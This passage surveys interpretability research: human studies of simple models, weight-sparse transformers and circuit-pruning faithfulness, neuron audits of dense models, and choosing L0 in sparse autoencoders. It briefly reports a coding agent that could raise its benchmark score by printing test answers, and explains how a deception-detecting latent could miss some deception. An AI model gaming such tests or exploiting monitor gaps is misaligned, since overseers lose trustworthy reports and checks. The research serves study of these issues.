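The researchers suggest two reasons why visible weights made people worse at correcting the model. A display full of numbers may distract people from the apartment itself. People who have just guessed the model's price correctly may also stick to that figure in their own estimate, even if it is too high. In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer did any harm. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, didn't ask them to guess the model's price. Visible weights still made them worse at correcting the model, so guessing can't be the whole cause. The difference disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, which fits the distraction explanation.

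These results come from laypeople doing one task with one kind of model. The eight-feature model also subtracted value for each additional room, to offset what it had already added for bedrooms and bathrooms, and this may have confused people. Visible weights did help the researchers, who designed the odd apartments by reading the model and seeing that it overvalued bathrooms. That would have been harder with a black box. A readable model may be more helpful to someone looking for its faults than to someone using it to price an apartment.

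### Length, new concepts and arithmetic

A feature count treats all features as equally hard to understand. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, using sets of if-then rules about the food preferences and medicines of imaginary aliens so that nobody could rely on outside knowledge. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, to check one, or to say whether changing the facts would change the answer.

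The researchers made the rules harder in different ways and measured how much longer people took to answer correctly. New concepts, each combining several conditions, slowed people the most, by roughly 20 seconds. Longer rule sets added about 10 seconds, and repeating the same conditions in more rules added a few seconds at most. People were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when it was written out in full in the rules. Packing several inputs into one named concept can therefore make a model look smaller but take longer to read. SAE latents may have the same problem, since each is a new concept the reader has to learn.

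None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so participants slowed down when the task was harder. They recruited 150 people for each of six experiments but analysed only 52 to 70 in each, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already do the task and had time to do it. A doctor with two minutes per patient might make mistakes instead of slowing down.

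Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, counted steps instead of features. They recruited 1,000 people, analysed the answers of 930, and asked each of them to work through three kinds of model by hand:

- a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions;
- a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability;
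- a small neural network.

Participants calculated a model's output for one input and then said what it would be after a small change to that input. They got both right 64% of the time for decision trees, 46% for logistic regressions and 36% for neural networks. For neural networks, their answers about the changed input were no better than guessing. All three kinds of model were trained on the same artificial datasets, which had between two and five input variables, so the number of variables cannot explain the differences.

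The number of operations explains some of these results. People took longer as the number rose, and with some neural networks they needed more than half an hour. Their accuracy clearly fell as the number rose only for decision trees, although the paper's abstract doesn't limit this finding to trees. The number depends on the input as well as the model. In one of the paper's examples, the same tree needs 17 operations for one input and 32 for another, because the second input follows a longer path.

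### Human studies from 2026

In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) began with an equation that predicted loan defaults from 42 features. They cut it to seven features with almost no loss of predictive performance, then rewrote it in three simpler forms: a sentence that keeps only the direction of each feature's effect, a scorecard that awards points, and a tally of how many conditions hold. They did the same with a fraud model, cutting it to four features.

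The 36 participants, mostly finance professionals and AI researchers, rated all three rewritten forms as easier than the equation. But for every form, including the equation, 92% to 100% of answers about how a stated condition affected the prediction were correct. The rewritten forms therefore showed no clear gain in comprehension, though the question was so easy that it left little room for one. The study is also weak evidence about the effect of feature counts, because the four forms of each model used the same features. The finance professionals chose the sentence as the best form in 57% of cases, while the AI researchers chose a scorecard or tally in 72%.

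*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) casts some doubt on the usual test of understanding, which is whether people can predict a model's decisions. In an online experiment, researchers showed participants explanations of which inputs had influenced an AI's decisions, and varied how correct the explanations were. More correct explanations did not necessarily help people predict the decisions. Either people made little use of the explanations, or prediction is too coarse a test to detect what they learned. The paper acknowledges that predicting a model is only one part of understanding it. The same limit applies to the apartment experiments, where the clearest benefit of a small model was in prediction.

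### Small models that an expert would reject

In 2000 the computer scientist Michael Pazzani noted that no study had shown that people find smaller models easier to comprehend. Alex Freitas, another computer scientist, added the objection in 2014 that size leaves out what a model's contents mean. An expert may find a very small model implausible, or its few variables may mean nothing to the person reading it. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (Piltaver, 2016) takes up this objection and treats comprehensibility as how easily people can use a model. Some earlier findings also support the objection. Lage and colleagues cite two studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to understand, and another in which people needed complete explanations to form an accurate picture of a system.

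*How Simple Can It Get?* contains examples of both problems, although its models were not designed to illustrate them. The seven-feature loan rule counts a high income as a sign that the borrower will default, the opposite of what a loan officer would expect. This may come from the way the features overlap, as with the extra rooms in the apartment model, but nothing in the rule explains it. Another model in the paper detects card fraud with only three features, but all three are anonymous mixtures of the original variables, so a reader can't say what any of them means.

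Shortening a rule can also change its results. A person's sex has almost no influence in the equation for account fraud. But the tally flags an account only if all four conditions hold, and one condition is that the person is of a particular sex, so it can't flag anyone of the other sex.

Cynthia Rudin, a prominent advocate of sparse models, argues that the definition of interpretability depends on the field, and she does not define it as sparsity. She considers sparsity often useful for tables of meaningful variables because of Miller's limit of about seven items. A sparse model also lets the reader see how the variables work together. Other constraints can exclude implausible models. For example, requiring that predicted risk never rises with income would have excluded the strange loan rule.

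This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that Freitas's objection discredits sparse models. It does not make the feature count a better measure, because the model is sensible due to its additional constraints and choice of variables, and neither is reflected in the count. The limit of seven is also hard to apply to a list of inputs because, as Lage and colleagues point out, the items people hold in mind can be complex. The letters CIAFBINSA are nine items to someone who doesn't recognise them and three to someone who sees the names of American agencies. An experienced doctor may be able to group twenty test results in a similar way.

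### Counting coefficients and nodes

Researchers still use size as a proxy for how easy a model is to understand, despite Freitas's objection. A catalogue of metrics from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) describes smaller explanations as generally easier to understand and more plausible to users. For decision trees, it lists depth and the number of nodes (the points where the tree tests a feature or gives a prediction). It also suggests using file size in bytes to measure any kind of explanation.

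In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen kinds of interpretable model on 216 datasets. They used sparsity as a stand-in for interpretability in linear models, and tree size in decision-based models. But they consider interpretability impossible to compare consistently and objectively across different kinds of model, so they mainly compared how well the sixteen predict.

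A single measure of size does not suit both linear models and decision trees. A linear model with seven non-zero coefficients needs seven multiplications and a sum for every case. A balanced tree with seven questions has fifteen nodes, counting its eight possible answers, but any one case passes through only three questions. The tree is therefore about twice the size of the linear model but takes less than half as many steps. Counting operations puts both models on the same scale, but Slack and colleagues could not show that the scale works across model types. Every neural network they tested needed more operations than every logistic regression, so the effect of the operation count was hard to separate from the effect of model type.

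### Language models as test readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now replace the participants with a language model. (Automated interpretability scores do something similar for single latents.) To score explanations of a model, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains two new models with the same architecture to predict the original model's answers, one with explanations and one without. The score is the difference in their accuracy. The paper justifies this by citing earlier work in which such scores correlated with people's ratings of how useful explanations were. That correlation is limited support, because people can rate an explanation highly even when it doesn't help them, as the participants' confidence in the apartment experiments suggests.

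Another risk, according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), is that a language model used as the substitute reader can predict correctly without using the explanation. Suppose it has to predict whether another model will label a film review as positive. It can judge the review without help and will usually be right, even if the explanation is useless.

In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) fit a model to invented data with unnamed variables, print the fitted model as text, and give a language model only that text and a question. For a linear model, the text might be y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01, and the question might be what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other variables are 0. The score is the share of 200 questions that the language model answers correctly. The questions fall into six categories, which include ranking the features by importance,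 predicting outputs and finding the input that would produce a given output. Because the questions are about a model's behaviour, the score can be used to compare a tree with an equation, which counts of nodes and coefficients cannot.

With GPT-4o as the reader, ordinary linear regression, which normally keeps every feature, scored 0.69, the highest of the sixteen existing methods. The sixteen also included the Lasso, a linear method that sets some coefficients to zero, so sparsity gave no clear advantage with this reader. Singh and colleagues then had a coding agent invent new kinds of model that would predict well and score well, and some of these reached 0.80. Because the agent could raise the score by cheating, the researchers told it not to print answers to the test questions inside the model's text, and they held back 157 of the 200 questions for a final check.

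Singh and colleagues want models that AI agents can read, so a language model is a suitable test reader. To check the score against an outcome, they also gave AI agents access to the new models. The agents' data analyses improved by 8% to 73% on a separate benchmark, although GPT-4o was the judge there too.

The score establishes less about human readers. A high score shows that the printed model contains the information needed to answer the questions and that at least one kind of reader can extract it. A low score may reflect a weakness of the reader. In one test GPT-4o failed to work backwards from an output to an input, although the equation contained everything it needed. The score also doesn't measure how long a person would take, and Lage and colleagues found that complexity made people slower. Nor can it show whether an expert would find the model plausible, because the variables are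 called x₀ and x₁ and have no real-world meaning. The six categories test whether the reader can work out what the model does, but not whether the reader would notice a bad prediction, as the people pricing a tiny apartment with three bathrooms needed to do.

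## Does setting most weights to zero make a language model easier to explain?

Small language models are easier to explain when most of their weights are zero, but they need far more computing power than ordinary models to reach the same ability. The usual method for finding circuits in them can also produce neat circuits that the full model doesn't use. It is unclear how much the zeros are needed, because researchers have recently understood the neurons in ordinary models better than many expected.

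In an ordinary, or dense, model, a neuron may have connections to thousands of others, so nobody can follow a decision by reading the weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, while requiring nearly all their weights to be zero, which removes most of the connections. The model then has less scope to spread one concept over many neurons, and a researcher has fewer connections to follow.

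### Training, pruning and counting edges

The models learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in Python code. After every training step, the procedure kept the largest values in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. All the weights were in use at the start of training, and the number kept fell gradually, usually over the first half of the run. The sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand.

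Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model must close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, depending on how the string began. In another, it must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task they looked for the smallest part of the model that could do it:

1. Give every node an on-off switch. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text), or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the running total that all layers share.
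2. Run the model on the task with some nodes off. A node that is off keeps a constant value, its average over the training text.
3. Adjust the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes that are on.
4. Keep the smallest set of nodes that reaches a target loss, normally 0.15. This corresponds to giving the correct option a probability of about 86%.
5. Count the edges, which are the non-zero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

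A model's interpretability score is the geometric mean of its circuits' edge counts on the 20 tasks, and lower is better. The geometric mean gives less weight to large values than an ordinary average does. For circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100 and the ordinary average is 505. A model can therefore score well even if one of its circuits is far too large to read.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that were equally good at predicting code in general. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. When the researchers deleted only the nodes in a circuit, performance on the task collapsed, so the model needed those nodes.

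### Quotation marks and brackets

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Early in the model, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where that value determines which mark the model writes. The main components of this circuit have 41 edges in total, so most of their connections are not used for this task.

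A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists. With a threshold of 0.15, for example, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, which correctly indicates a nested list, but two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should write one closing bracket where it needs two.

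The full model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. An extra opening bracket in a comment also caused the model to make the error the circuit implied. These results are stronger evidence than the edge count, because the researchers used the circuit to predict the full model's errors on inputs they had not used to find the circuit.

Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, though, and chose them because they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day. The bracket circuit was small, but its channels had 283 edges to the rest of the model, and related parts that the researchers left out of their description had another 1,217. They state that circuit size is "only a proxy for interpretability" and that their score does not fully capture what people mean by the word.

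### The price of the zeros

If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero shrinks the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting code. A wider model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and predicts code better. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is very small by current standards.

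Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. One reason is that modern chips multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, so zeros scattered through a block save little work. The OECD's catalogue recommends sparsity partly because zero weights reduce computation, but these models need more of it.

Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the largest dense ones, so they suggest using a sparse model to help explain a dense one. They trained the two side by side, with "bridges" that translate the activity of each layer from one model to the other. In a test with four-layer models, they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark from double to single, translated the change, and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker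 on a second task, and they call this part of the work preliminary.

### A neat circuit for a nonsense task

In February 2026, Drori, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, repeated the work with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, telling questions from statements, only some of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable.

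Drori then tested whether the circuits were faithful, meaning that they described the computation the full model performs. They might not have been, because researchers working on vision tasks had earlier got good performance from networks with random weights just by choosing which parts to switch off. Those networks had learned nothing, so their performance must have come from the choice of parts.

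One of Drori's tasks was to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. In the nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No sensible model of English has a circuit for this, but pruning found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes, so circuit size did distinguish the two tasks to some extent, but a researcher who saw only the 30-node circuit would have no reason to suspect it.

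Some nodes also had different roles before and after pruning. One node detected questions in the pruned model, but in the full model its value at the end of a sentence did not show whether the sentence was a question. In another case, the full model relied on an attention head to look back at the name. The pruned circuit left out this step. Its version of the head spread attention evenly over all the words, which worked only because the remaining nodes were active on names and almost nowhere else.

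The last test used sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", which the model should continue with "her", the pronoun for the first person. In the examples used for pruning, the two people were always of opposite genders, so the model could get the right answer either by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name or by choosing the one that doesn't match the second. Only matching the first name works when both people are of the same gender.

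The full model got 89% of the opposite-gender sentences right and 81% of the same-gender ones, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 kept only a circuit for the second rule, and that circuit failed almost completely on same-gender sentences. Someone who relied on it would have expected the model to fail on same-gender sentences, which the model usually gets right.

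### How deletion creates a circuit

Deleting nodes changes the model, and pruning searches for the deletions that give the best score. Suppose that, after a male name, node A raises the score of "is" by 3 and node B lowers it by 3, while both do nothing after a female name. In the full model they cancel out, and the name has no effect on "is". If the search deletes B, the model starts to write "is" after male names, and A seems to explain a behaviour that the full model did not have. A model with just 100 nodes has about 10³⁰ possible subsets, so a search has many chances to find deletions that happen to improve the score by creating new behaviour.

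Another cause is rescaling. Before a model chooses a word, it divides its final activity by the size of that activity. If the full model's final activity has size 100 and includes a push of 2 towards "she", the push is 0.02 after rescaling. If pruning halves the push to 1 but reduces the activity to size 4, the rescaled push is 0.25, more than twelve times as strong. When Drori kept the full model's scaling during pruning, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They also gave better answers on the same-gender sentences in a larger model but worse ones in a smaller model, so this change alone does not solve the problem.

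Drori blames these failures on the pruning method, not weight-sparse training, and considers the tests weak evidence on whether such training is promising. Drori also set deleted nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues fixed them at their averages. Drori later thought that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though this would have taken about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name.

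Gao and colleagues expected that replacing nodes' values with fixed averages would harm performance much more often than help it, and so would rarely make a model look more interpretable than it is. Drori's experiments don't directly refute this, but they show why it needs checking. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing. Under this test, a node outside the circuit must be replaceable by any value it takes on ordinary text, not only by its average. If the values of two nodes supposedly mean the same thing, they must also be interchangeable.

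Researchers who split a model's weights into simpler components have suggested deleting only some of the nodes outside the circuit, chosen at random. If those nodes don't matter, the output should be the same whichever of them are missing. In the example above, a circuit that contains A but not B fails this test, because it produces "is" only when B is off. In a tougher version, an adversary chooses the deletions that do the most damage. The adversary must make one choice for a whole batch of texts; otherwise it could exploit random noise in each text and break even a faithful circuit. Nobody has yet shown whether the 16-fold advantage holds under a pruning method of this kind.

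Methods other than pruning can also favor misleading circuits. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) examines transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. Researchers train them to stand in for a model's layers, then trace connections through them. Suppose a model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas by first working out that the state is Texas. The transcoder can give the right answer through a direct link from Dallas to Austin, leaving out the model's intermediate step. In a toy model whose true circuit was known, the paper found that common sparsity penalties can encourage such shortcuts. Its evidence from real language models is preliminary.

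### One weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) delete a single weight, find the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to describe what those places have in common. This method doesn't require choosing a task or deleting most of the model. The description is written as a short program that can be checked automatically. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the description was that the current word is "import" or "from".

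To test this description, the researchers removed the weight everywhere and then put it back only at "import" and "from", which undid all the damage. Putting it back everywhere except at those two words undid none of it. A weight passes if its description accounts for at least 75% of the damage, the rest of the text accounts for no more than 25%, and the description applies to at most half of the text. The last condition rules out descriptions such as "any word".

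The table shows the share of non-zero weights that passed. To count in the strictest column, a weight's average score on ten new text samples had to pass reliably.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

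The two story models, both from Drori, are the best comparison because they share a design and training text. On the strictest test, the sparse model's share of interpretable weights was more than six times the other's. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which does not match any column. The rates varied by as much as 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, but the four models ranked in the same order in every case the researchers tried.

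These results support weight-sparse training without relying on the pruning method that Drori criticised. But even in the better sparse model, 85% of the non-zero weights failed the strictest test. Some of these weights may have a clear role that the test misses, because its descriptions deal mainly with individual words and their neighbours. The descriptions also show only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

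Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that most parameters in a sparse model have an explanation if one counts the zeros, which do nothing. But the share of parameters explained in this way is a poor measure of how well people understand the model. If 99% of a model's weights were zero, 99% would count as explained even if nobody could explain any of the others, and explaining 15% of the others would raise the share only to 99.15%.

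### Circuits among ordinary neurons

Many researchers have assumed that to explain a model they must impose sparsity, either on its weights or with a sparse autoencoder, because ordinary neurons mix too many concepts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model, mainly on choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are" to agree with a subject.

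Faithfulness measures how well a circuit reproduces the full model's preference. Suppose the model scores "are" 4 points above "is", and the gap is 0 when every node is fixed at its average. A circuit that gives a gap of 3.6 on its own has a faithfulness of 0.9. Completeness is tested by removing the circuit and repeating the calculation on the rest of the model, so the ideal result is 0. Circuits of about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures, and circuits made of sparse-autoencoder latents were no smaller.

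Part of the improvement came from using each neuron's activity before the layer mixed its neurons' signals together. Earlier work often used the layer's output, after this mixing. The change made circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues also used a better way to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the answer.

Researchers asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. On most of a set of 50 such questions, changing one neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. These interventions are good evidence that the chosen neurons matter, but the six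 groups leave out the other 234 neurons.

Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The number of connections is a bigger obstacle. On the verb task, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness, while the sparse model's circuit for closing strings had nine. This shows that a circuit with few neurons can still be unreadable, but it isn't a fair measure of the benefit of sparse training because the tasks and models are very different.

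Their faithfulness score also measures only the output, so a circuit that reaches the same answer in a different way can still score well. Drori expects circuits found this way to be more faithful than pruned ones, because the method does not search directly for the set of nodes with the lowest loss, but Drori thinks somebody should check this.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from Anthropic, rewrites a dense one-layer model with 2.9 million weights as direct links between words, positions, features and predictions. This produces about 331 million links, many of which are side effects of fitting so much into a small model. For example, the strongest link from the word fragment "IN" to a following fragment is to "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training text.

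Removing the 70% of links with the least effect on the predictions hardly changed the model's loss, but it left about 99 million links, 34 times the number of weights in the original model. A link's size was also a poor guide to its importance, because helpful and harmful links occurred at every size. This model was already partly sparse, but not sparse enough for a person to read what remained.

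### Are ordinary neurons already clean?

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, makes a much bolder claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of 15 October 2026. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a dense language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained. (A neuron's value can be positive or negative, and the audit counts the two sides, or poles, separately.)

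Cammarata thinks researchers, Cammarata included, misread evidence as showing that neurons combine unrelated concepts. In a well-known example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The essay attributes this to the neuron detecting a pointed, V-like shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Other neurons may start with one pattern and add related ones. For example, one neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

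If this is right, a neuron with a puzzling list of triggers may need a better description rather than a sparser model. Cammarata also argues that understanding one neuron helps researchers interpret its neighbours, so the work should get easier over time.

Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The increase from 1.7% to 90% is easy to misread as a sudden leap because, as the blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything*, the comparison is not like for like. In a closer comparison reported by the Hindustan Times, Cammarata used modern AI tools on a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL and found that about 70% had one main meaning. The sampling error for that result is usually no more than about four percentage points. The definition of "one main meaning" is a larger source of uncertainty, since a broad enough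 description can cover almost any list of triggers. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim guarded against this by testing each description on new text and rejecting those that applied too widely.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of its examples still mix concepts. According to IBTimes UK, Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis, and a technical paper is still to come.

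Nanda also doubts that researchers can guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does, even if they understand part of it. The Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A researcher would have to trace how the two neurons work together to find the plan, because correct labels for each would not reveal it. That is still not easy in dense models because their circuits are so large.

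## Is there a right number of active features?

The L0 of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the average number of latents active on one token. On artificial data built from known features, an SAE finds those features only if its L0 is close to the data's true L0. Too low an L0 does more damage than too high an L0, so a sparser SAE is not always better. Nobody knows whether a real language model has a true L0.

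### The usual plot

An SAE's two aims, accurate reconstruction and few active latents, conflict because every extra latent can reduce the error. Researchers therefore train SAEs at several values of L0 and plot reconstruction error against L0. Each training method gives a curve, and researchers usually consider the method with the lower curve better. A low error means the SAE leaves out little of the model's activity. With a low L0, there are fewer descriptions to read for each token. A low L0 also helps pick out one decomposition where several would fit, as in the example of French, law and cooking.

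Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, preferred a training method called TopK, which keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. This lets researchers choose L0 directly instead of adjusting a penalty to reach it. At the same L0, TopK gave a lower error than the standard method.

According to a footnote in the same paper, the best possible position on the plot can be worthless. An infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every possible state of the layer perfectly with one active latent, because it could have a separate latent for each state, like a language with a different word for every sentence.

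The two-neuron layer for French, law and cooking is a small example of the problem. Suppose an SAE has 360 latents, one for each degree of the circle. Every point's direction is within half a degree of some latent's, so that latent alone can reconstruct the point with a squared error below 0.01% of its squared length. A French text activates the latent at 0 degrees, a French legal text the one at 60 degrees, and a French recipe the one at 300 degrees. L0 is 1 and the error is almost zero, but no latent represents French, because each of the three texts activates a different one.

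Gao and colleagues (2024) also scored SAEs in other ways, and the scores were best at different values of L0. When more latents were active, simple word patterns described them less well, but single latents matched known concepts better and removing one affected fewer of the model's predictions. These trends no longer held when L0 came close to the number of neurons.

### Five latents for eleven features

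In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested what happens when L0 is wrong. They made artificial data from 50 known features whose directions were all at right angles to each other. On average, 11 features were active at a time, and some tended to occur together or separately. They then trained SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 or 18.

The SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of several features. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures.

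Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE by hand from the 50 correct directions and allowed it only five active latents. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the mixed latents. The correct dictionary would look worse on the usual plot, and a researcher using that plot would reject it.

An example in their proof shows why mixing reduces the error. Suppose 40% of texts concern law alone, 40% law and money, and 20% neither. The two features have directions at right angles and a strength of 1, so the true L0 is 1.2, but the SAE can use only one latent at a time. A latent that represents law alone rebuilds the first group perfectly but misses money in the second, for an average error of 0.4 across all texts. A latent that mixes law and money in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4 has an error of 0.31 on the first group and 0.08 on the second, for an average of about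 0.15.

Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, repeatedly changes an SAE's weights by a small amount in whichever direction reduces the error. If the latent starts out pointing exactly at law, tilting it slightly towards money (by 0.1) reduces the error by about 0.20 on texts about both subjects and raises it by 0.01 on texts about law alone. For small tilts, the reduction grows in proportion to the tilt, but the increase grows with its square, so the first small step away from the correct answer always lowers the overall error. In a smaller test with five features and a true L0 of 2, the researchers started an SAE at the correct dictionary but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it to mixed latents.

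Features that tended not to occur together also became mixed, but with a minus sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of Harry Potter, because the two rarely occur together. The evidence for negative mixing comes from the experiment and not from their proof, which covers SAEs without the constant terms that real ones have. In that setting, the first step is always towards a positive mixture.

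Too high an L0 causes a different problem, because the spare latents let an SAE reconstruct its input perfectly in several ways. With two active latents, it can reconstruct a text about law from one latent for "law plus money" and another for "law minus money", even though neither stands for law alone. The training objective doesn't favor this solution over the correct one, which may be why the damage is easier to undo than the damage from too low an L0. When the researchers started training at an L0 of 20 and lowered it to 11, the SAE still learned the correct features, but when they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

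### Looking for the right value in a real model

Nobody can compare a real model's latents with its true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the SAE alone. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their decoder directions become more alike. The decoder-similarity measure is the average size of the cosine over all pairs of the h latents:

c = (2 / h(h − 1)) Σ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|, summed over pairs i < j

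Here dᵢ is the direction of latent i. Ignoring the sign of each cosine keeps positive and negative mixing from cancelling out. In the artificial data, c was lowest at the true L0 of 11, and it was still roughly lowest there when the researchers put the 50 features into 40 dimensions, which forced their directions to overlap.

They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. In layer 5, c rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200 and was nearly flat over a wide range above that, so it showed which values were too low but not which was best. Sparse probing, averaged over more than 100 tasks, also worked best at an L0 of about 200. In layer 12, c was lowest at an L0 near 200 for one common type of SAE and between 250 and 300 for another. Most publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, which is too low by this measure.

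The agreement with sparse probing is the best evidence for the measure, because probing uses labelled concepts and c does not. Without that agreement, a low c would prove little, because even random directions are almost at right angles to each other in a layer with thousands of neurons. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using c together with other tests, and think it will be most useful where no labelled concepts exist, as in models of biology or chemistry.

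An L0 of 200 also weakens the argument that sparsity makes a model easier to read. Accounting for one token would mean reading about 200 descriptions, far beyond Miller's limit of about seven items. Lowering L0 to 20 would shorten the list, but if the measure is right, more of the descriptions would describe mixtures.

### Absorption and splitting

Even with a sensible L0, a latent can fail to activate on an input that has its feature, while a more specific latent activates instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports this error in every language-model SAE tested. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2b, a latent that seemed to stand for "starts with S" was active on most words that begin with S, but not on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead.

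The second latent had taken over part of the first one's function. Its direction contained some of the "starts with S" direction, and removing the latent made the model much less likely to name S as the word's first letter. After the researchers took out the part that pointed towards "starts with S", removing the rest of the latent had no significant effect.

Absorption happens because it reduces the number of active latents. The word "short" always starts with S, so representing the word and its first letter separately takes two active latents. If the "short" latent includes the S direction, one latent gives an equally accurate reconstruction. The absorbed version therefore looks better on the usual plot of error against L0, because its L0 is lower. *C²R* (2026) proves for a simple case that both the L1 penalty and TopK favour such solutions when the reconstruction is equally good.

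This matters for safety monitoring. Suppose a latent seems to represent deception, and every text that activates it strongly is deceptive. It could still fail to activate on one kind of deception that has its own latent. Checking the texts that activate it most would not reveal this gap, because the texts it misses don't activate it.

Chanin and colleagues also found a clear case of feature splitting, in which an SAE had one latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". They don't consider this a serious problem, since both latents are easy to identify and someone may want the distinction. Absorption and splitting both became more common as L0 fell.

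Splitting can also occur when the data have no finer structure. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) uses artificial data that consist of two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so the natural description has two latents. According to a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a dictionary with 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower combined error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary with two, across a wide range of penalty strengths. A larger number of latents therefore does not by itself show that an SAE has found finer distinctions in the model.

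Larger tests with known features confirm that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs well while recovering the features poorly. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on artificial data in which some features occur only when others do. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no run recovered the whole dictionary.

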